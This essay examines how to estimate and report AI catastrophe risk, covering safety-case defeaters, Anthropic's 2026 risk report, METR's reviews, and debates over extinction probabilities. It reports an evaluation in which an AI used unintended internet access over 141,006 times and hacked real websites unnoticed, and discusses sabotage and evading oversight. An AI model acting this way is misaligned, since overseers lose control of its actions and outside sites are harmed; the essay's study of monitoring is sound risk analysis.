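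The method's main protection against such mistakes is a search for "defeaters", reasons to doubt some part of the argument. Suppose the claim is that staff can shut the system down within a day, and the evidence is a test they passed. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a record of an earlier shutdown that took three days. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself, such as half of the test's logs being missing. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as the staff having passed because they knew the test was coming.

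Barrett and colleagues raise such a doubt about their own example, noting that staff might not follow the emergency procedure under pressure. They want people from outside the company to look for defeaters, since developers have blind spots about their own systems. They propose prioritizing defeaters by how much each would damage the logic or lower the confidence, how likely it is to hold up, and how much work it would take to resolve.

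A search for defeaters that finds none has the same weakness as a clean test record, because its value depends on whether the reviewers would have found a defeater if one existed. An afternoon's review by three friendly colleagues provides much less reassurance than a month's review by a hostile expert with full access.

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the absolute confidence figures at the top of an argument carry little significance. They recommend using them only to compare versions of an argument or to decide where more work would help most. A developer could use the figures to choose which doubt to investigate next, but a regulator couldn't meaningfully require 95 per cent confidence. The two sides seem fairly close on the decision that concerned Graydon and Holloway, which was whether to put a critical system into service.

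People who work with safety cases are mostly sceptical as well. Of 19 practitioners in an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively, five had no clear opinion and one viewed them positively. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce the qualitative information behind a claim to a single number. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful opinions on the probabilities that went into them.

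Barrett and colleagues tried to make the inputs less subjective by having language models act as a panel of experts. They used a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see the panel's answers and revise their own. Outsiders can rerun such a panel and read its reasoning, which they can't do with a developer's private judgement, but repeatable estimates aren't necessarily accurate. Barrett and colleagues concluded that credible figures were very difficult to obtain, though the work of producing them could still improve a safety case.

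### Two ways to reach "low"

Anthropic's August 2026 report gives its conclusions in words. It covers the models the company had on 15 July, including "Model 2", which it uses only internally. The report makes eight claims about misalignment. One is that the models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get round Anthropic's oversight unnoticed. Another is that it is "very unlikely" that the models have severe misalignment that shows up across many situations without Anthropic knowing about it. A third is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

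There is a formula behind the words. As Mowshowitz describes it, Anthropic adds up the risk from three kinds of misalignment: the kind it knows about, the unknown kind that shows up widely, and the unknown kind that appears only in particular contexts. For each kind it considers:

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

This is a quantitative risk model with adjectives instead of numbers. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts anyone can measure its terms. He also thinks "somewhat likely to be mitigated" is too optimistic. If a model were widely misaligned and Anthropic didn't know, Anthropic's checks would already have failed, so there would be less reason to expect its safeguards to work. He is objecting that Anthropic hasn't properly conditioned one factor on another, a familiar fault in models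 that do use numbers.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic considers the risk "very low" if its claims are right but rates it "low" because of increased uncertainty. The rating therefore combines the probability of harm with confidence in the argument. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the previous report's rating was "very low" and that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents for the change. Someone who saw only the two ratings couldn't tell whether Anthropic thought its models had become more dangerous or was less sure of its own reasoning.

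Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, reviewed this part of the report in October in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that the company had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

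The quality of the monitoring matters because Anthropic relies partly on not having seen some kinds of misbehaviour. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is attempting sabotage. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1 per cent if monitoring would catch sabotage nine times out of ten, but only to about 7 per cent if it would catch it three times out of ten. Mowshowitz gives a reason to worry that the monitoring is closer to the lower rate. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, he writes, an AI had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

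METR also judged a conclusion separately from the argument for it when it reviewed another of Anthropic's threat models, in which AI takes over research and development. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from this was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. In November, METR published a review of the August version (2026), this time after seeing much more private data. It agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

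A single figure for misalignment risk would have hidden the disagreement about why it was low. Neither Anthropic nor METR gave the probabilities in the following table, which exaggerates the contrast between them. (Anthropic also relies on limited capability, since the first of its claims is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.)

| | Someone who trusts alignment and safeguards | Someone who trusts limited capability |
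|---|---|---|
| The model attempts serious sabotage | 2% | 20% |
| It is capable enough to succeed if nothing stops it | 50% | 1% |
| The safeguards fail to stop it | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of successful sabotage | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The same, for a successor that is capable enough with probability 80% | 0.16% | 8% |

Both people would report a 0.1 per cent risk for the current model, and both might call it low. Their estimates for a more capable successor with the same alignment and safeguards differ by a factor of 50. The second person would want a new assessment before anyone used that successor, even inside the company, but a regulator who had received only the 0.1 per cent figure wouldn't know to ask for one.

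## False precision and how estimates are reported

Someone who reads a risk estimate in a summary may see only the number, without the assumptions, disagreements and guesses known to whoever worked it out. Carlsmith's figure of "5 per cent", for example, doesn't show his premises, his doubts about them or his reviewers' very different totals.

Words can preserve some disagreement that a single number hides. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes an American intelligence report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin meant to help Donald Trump, while the National Security Agency had only "moderate confidence". An averaged probability would have concealed this split. But the report's wording didn't show how likely any of the three agencies thought the claim was.

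A probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose two analysts each give a hospital a 10 per cent chance of an attack this year. One has records from 2,000 similar hospitals, of which 200 were attacked. The other has a hunch that deserves about as much weight as records from ten hospitals. Both should accept the same bets today. If they then learn that another similar hospital was attacked, the first analyst's estimate stays at about 10 per cent and the second's rises to about 18. A manager deciding whether to wait for more information therefore needs to know how much evidence supports the estimate.

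### What readers infer from an exact figure

People often take exactness as a sign of knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments by Daniel Oppenheimer and his colleagues at UCLA. In one, volunteers judged people who answered a geography question with "20.85 miles" to be more confident than people who answered "21 miles". In the other, volunteers guessing prices with help from an audience preferred advisers who suggested figures like $63 to those who suggested figures like $60. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) attribute this to the conversational norm that speakers should give only as much detail as they can support. The effect disappears when listeners doubt the speaker's expertise or honesty.

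However, extra digits can make an estimate less believable. Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, gave 3,422 American adults an imaginary lifetime risk of kidney cancer. Some saw 2 per cent, and others saw a nearby figure with up to three decimal places, such as 2.133. The whole number was slightly more believable and easier to remember, and it made the risk feel slightly smaller. One possible reason is that people doubt anyone can know their cancer risk to a thousandth of a per cent, although they know a distance can be measured to a hundredth of a mile. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a similar "congruence principle", that an estimate should be only as precise as its subject allows.

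Rounding 12.8 per cent to 13, as a careful author might do with the narrow simulated interval for loss of control, removes the least important part of the false precision, because "13 per cent" still implies that somebody can distinguish that risk from one of 5 or 30 per cent. For human extinction, even the order of magnitude can depend on how the question is put. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which college graduates gave a median chance of 2 per cent that AI would cause extinction by 2100. In a follow-up survey, the researchers mentioned some very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000.

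The examples may have pushed people towards tiny numbers, or the percentages may have pushed them towards large ones. Either way, as titotal points out, at least one of the two answers must be wrong by a huge factor. The respondents were members of the public. Experts might be more consistent, but their answers also need some independent support.

### The case against extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no such support exists. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept such forecasts as research or as a guide for companies, but object when governments use them to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly. They think a government owes people a reason for restricting their freedom, and that a forecaster's number doesn't provide one.

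Insurers justify their predictions about a driver with the accident records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. People have proposed reference classes for extinction by AI, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that predictions about AI extinction differ from the insurers' predictions in degree, since no event exactly repeats an earlier one.

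A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power would match a human brain. Even if they are right, their estimates don't show whether people would keep control of the resulting AI.

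Without past cases or a theory, forecasters must rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction before 2100. A quarter of the experts gave 0.25 per cent or less, and another quarter gave 12 per cent or more. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Participants had months to persuade each other and could earn money by succeeding, but few changed their minds.

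Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions could not reveal a tendency to overstate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1 per cent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Few ordinary questions involve such small risks, so the two would have almost the same score. They calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

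This goes too far, because the calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Someone testing whether the second forecaster exaggerates would ask her only about unlikely events. If she gave 1 per cent to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happened, there would be good reason to think her figures too high, just as 300 trials without a failure count against a failure rate of 1 per cent. But the test would show only that she exaggerates the chance of events such as earthquakes and coups. Whether she also exaggerates the chance of extinction by AI depends on how similar the questions are, so the lack of a reference class is still the stronger objection.

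Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the forecasts are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to study its risks. They set aside possible reasons for underestimation because they think those who want restrictions must justify them. This would be reasonable if doing nothing were known to be safe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to use rough and contested probabilities because they have nothing better.

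### A forecaster's reply

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that everyone makes claims about the future, and that putting them in words rather than numbers makes them harder to check. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much. Her question is fair because their claim is itself a forecast that compares the risk under two policies.

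Hickman gives an example of two people who disagree about the chance of extinction from AI. One puts it at one in a million and the other at 10 per cent. Both consider an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1 per cent chance and, if it happened, would raise her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The other person thinks the attack is 80 per cent likely and would raise their estimate only to 10.2 per cent.

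The example makes a better case for numbers than Hickman seems to have intended, because the sceptic's figures contradict each other. A 1 per cent chance of the attack times a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it is one in 100,000, so her overall estimate can't be ten times smaller than that. If she had said only that extinction was "extremely unlikely" and that an attack would make her "more concerned", nobody could have found the mistake.

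Hickman's other main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus opened a question about it on 11 December 2021, and within days the forecasters' combined estimate was 34 per cent. It was 45 per cent in late January and jumped to 70 per cent on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. The forecasters did well, but they had many earlier invasions to draw on, fresh evidence every week and an answer within three months. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that these forecasts were good and still reject a figure for extinction by 2100.

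The two sides disagree less about what to forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of nearer, better-defined events, such as AI's effect on jobs. Hickman thinks policymakers should care less about the exact distribution of extinction estimates than about what could lead to a catastrophe. They still disagree about whether anyone can usefully connect the nearer events to extinction with a probability.

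### What words and rounding lose

In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30 per cent. Their written report to President Kennedy gave the plan "a fair chance of success". The report's author thought readers would understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable, and he approved the Bay of Pigs invasion.

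Readers often misinterpret phrases such as "very likely" even when they have the official definitions. Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, define "very likely" as a probability above 90 per cent. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey in 17 languages with almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, readers took the phrases to mean probabilities much closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, most put "very likely" at around 70 per cent, even though they had the table of definitions. Printing the range beside the phrase each time brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning, and doubled the share who interpreted the most extreme phrases correctly.

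These studies show that readers lose information when forecasters use words, but not that the forecasters had precise information to begin with. Friedman and his co-authors tested whether they did, using 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a broader category. With three equal categories, for instance, every forecast above 67 per cent became 83.3 per cent. They then measured how much the squared gap between forecast and outcome grew.

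| Average increase in error | Seven official phrases | Three confidence levels | Two categories, likely and unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236% | 562% |

Rounding made the forecasts worse in every group, so the detail contained real information. The increases in error for superforecasters look large partly because their errors were small to start with. For everyone else, replacing numbers with the seven phrases that American intelligence agencies use lost very little accuracy, provided that readers knew exactly what each phrase meant, though Budescu's results suggest that they usually don't.

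It is unclear how far this carries over to AI catastrophes. Friedman and colleagues note that their forecasts looked ahead 76 days on average, and that the data can't show whether precision helps over several years. Extinction estimates also fall at the bottom of the scale. If the scale has seven equal categories, the lowest runs from 0 to 14 per cent, which includes both the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent and the 12 per cent at which the top quarter of AI experts' estimates began. Rounding within the lowest category made superforecasters much less accurate, but it slightly improved the median score for forecasters as a whole.

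The scoring rule is also poorly suited to rare disasters. If a catastrophe doesn't happen, a forecast of one in a thousand gets a penalty of only 0.000001 and a forecast of one in a million gets practically none, but the two would justify very different spending on prevention. The study therefore supports using exact probabilities for the short-range parts of a risk model, such as whether ransomware attacks will increase next quarter. It leaves open whether anyone can tell a 0.4 per cent chance of extinction from a 3 per cent chance.

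*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments on how numerical probabilities affect national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. But when the professionals made their own estimates, using numbers increased their overconfidence, especially among the weaker forecasters.

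Forecasters often round to avoid seeming overconfident, but rounding discards part of the estimate without telling the reader how firm it is. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Gregory Lewis, 2023) recommends giving the exact estimate and saying how easily it would change. A forecaster might write "12 per cent, but a day's research could easily move me to 5 or 25". This would have distinguished the analyst with 2,000 hospital records from the one with a hunch, though it relies on forecasters knowing how easily their own opinions would change.

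### When the argument itself may be wrong

A range around an estimate usually takes the model for granted. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider what to believe when the whole argument might be flawed. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. As with the sum over possible worlds, the total is the risk in each case, weighted by how likely that case is:

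P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A report that puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million has estimated only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would then be 1 per cent. The total risk is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in 10,000. Across 100 million such reports, we would expect 99 catastrophes among the 99 million with sound arguments and 10,000 among the million with flawed ones. Almost all the risk comes from the possibility of error, so halving the report's estimate would hardly change the total.

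The two added inputs are judgements, and the total depends heavily on them.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total, when the model's figure is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1 in 500,000 |

Ord and colleagues cite some evidence for the first column, an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny that the top journals get. They regard this as a minimum for serious errors, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Evidence for the second column is much harder to find, and they admit that they have "very little idea" of the right value for their main example, the Large Hadron Collider.

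Their account of an earlier collider shows how differently the two inputs can behave. A 1999 analysis put the chance that the collider would create a form of matter able to destroy the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the risk the argument was supposed to limit. The collider had run for five years when two researchers found a real flaw. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been around to observe its destruction. The conclusion that the risk was tiny still held despite the flaw, because their corrected limit was even lower than the original, at less than one in a trillion per year.

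The formula is also useful in reverse. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of destroying the Earth had to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of destroying the Earth given a flawed argument had to be below 0.15 per cent. The collider's defenders then had a specific claim to justify, and could use a second argument that didn't share the first one's assumptions.

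For AI, the formula matters most when a developer claims that a risk is tiny. It has less effect on a figure like Carlsmith's 5 per cent, which it can raise or lower. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the argument behind that figure is flawed, the total risk is 4.2 per cent when the risk given a flawed argument is 1 per cent, and 10 per cent when that risk is 30 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor similarly observe that no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong. They conclude that such risk estimates should be kept out of policy, while Ord and colleagues conclude that reassuring ones should be distrusted. The second conclusion seems safer, because doubt about an argument that a risk is negligible is a reason not to rely on it. But the formula can't supply a reliable figure to replace the argument's estimate.

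### Reports that keep more of the story

An analyst could report the invented risk to the hospital in several ways.

| Format | What the report might contain |
|---|---|
| Single figure | 3 per cent |
| Band | Between 1 and 10 per cent |
| Assumption register | 3 per cent, if gangs keep choosing hospitals because they pay; review this if the law bans ransom payments |
| Sensitivity analysis | 3 per cent, but from 0.8 to 5 depending on how often staff open the email |
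| Several models | 3 per cent in one model, 6 per cent in another that includes the old server |
| Conditional tree | 3 per cent now; 8 per cent if a gang attacks a neighbouring hospital first, and 2 per cent if not |
| Storyline | An account of how the attack would unfold and what would have stopped it, without a probability |

Reporting an estimate as a band, as in the adapted risk assessment for AI, avoids false precision. But it hides the difference between 1.1 and 9.9 per cent, which fall in the same band, and exaggerates the difference between 9.9 and 10.1 per cent, which fall in different bands.

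The register records the gang's motive. Jackson and colleagues would also use it to decide when to update the model, for example after the release of a much more capable AI system. The hospital's analyst wouldn't have to wait for an annual review to notice that a new law had removed the gang's reason for attacking. Maintaining the register takes work, because a model with 50 inputs may have hundreds of assumptions, and somebody has to watch for news about each one.

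Sensitivity analysis takes less work and shows which inputs are worth the extra work. If doubling an input barely changes the result, an error in that input matters little. Jackson and colleagues warn that conclusions can also shift a lot across plausible inputs. Readers should know when this happens before they rely on the central figure. But the analysis can vary only what is in the model, so no change to the three probabilities in the event tree would have revealed the old server.

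Comparing several models can reveal such an omission if the modellers didn't all leave out the same thing. It also keeps disagreement visible, unless somebody averages the results. Jackson and colleagues mention a method from weather forecasting that gives more weight to models that have predicted well. Weather forecasters can check their models' predictions every day, but nobody can yet rank models of AI catastrophe by past accuracy.

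The Forecasting Research Institute developed conditional trees to find out which nearer events matter most to a distant risk. Interviewers ask experts what would change their minds about a risk such as extinction by AI. Forecasters then estimate the chance of each such event, and the chance of extinction with and without it. In the hospital example, an attack on the neighbouring hospital has a one in six chance, and the estimates are 8 per cent with that attack and 2 per cent without it, which gives a weighted average of 3 per cent. The tree preserves part of the causal account, because it shows what the forecaster expects to lead to what. Readers can also watch for the nearer events long before the catastrophe. However, the method needs conditional estimates, and people tend to adjust too little when they only imagine an event. The tree also grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no events have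 1,024 possible combinations.

### Storylines without probabilities

Some climate scientists use storylines, which describe events without assigning them probabilities. In 2018 Theodore Shepherd and his colleagues described a storyline as a physically consistent account of how past events unfolded or how future ones plausibly could. For example, a researcher might estimate how much worse a past flood would have been in a warmer climate. A town can use that estimate to check its drains without knowing how likely that particular flood is.

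Modellers could do the same for AI by taking a real ransomware attack on a hospital and asking how it would have gone if the gang had used a more capable AI system. The account would again include the nurse and the night shift, and the hospital could see which defence would have failed first. But it couldn't tell from the storyline whether to spend its money on that defence or on a new fire alarm. People also find detailed storylines like this more probable than they should.

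In 2001, climate researchers argued about whether to assign probabilities to emissions scenarios. The IPCC had published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions, grouped into four families, each with its own storyline, and had declined to say which were more likely. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers needed probabilities, and that readers would make up their own if the experts didn't provide them. Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had led the work on the scenarios, and Arnulf Grübler replied that emissions depend on social and political choices, which don't have probabilities in the way that physical processes do. They feared that probabilities invented by experts would hide the uncertainty.

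Later events partly supported Schneider. Many studies treated one of the highest emissions scenarios in a later set as the expected future, although its designers hadn't presented it that way. But Nakicenovic and Grübler had identified a real difficulty, because people who read a forecast may act in ways that change the outcome. Suppose experts think there is an 80 per cent chance that a government will regulate a dangerous kind of AI, and put the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent with regulation and 21 per cent without it. Their overall estimate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21, or 5 per cent. If the government reads only the 5 per cent and decides that it needn't regulate, the risk is 21 per cent. The experts should give it the two conditional figures instead, and leave out their guess about whether it will regulate.
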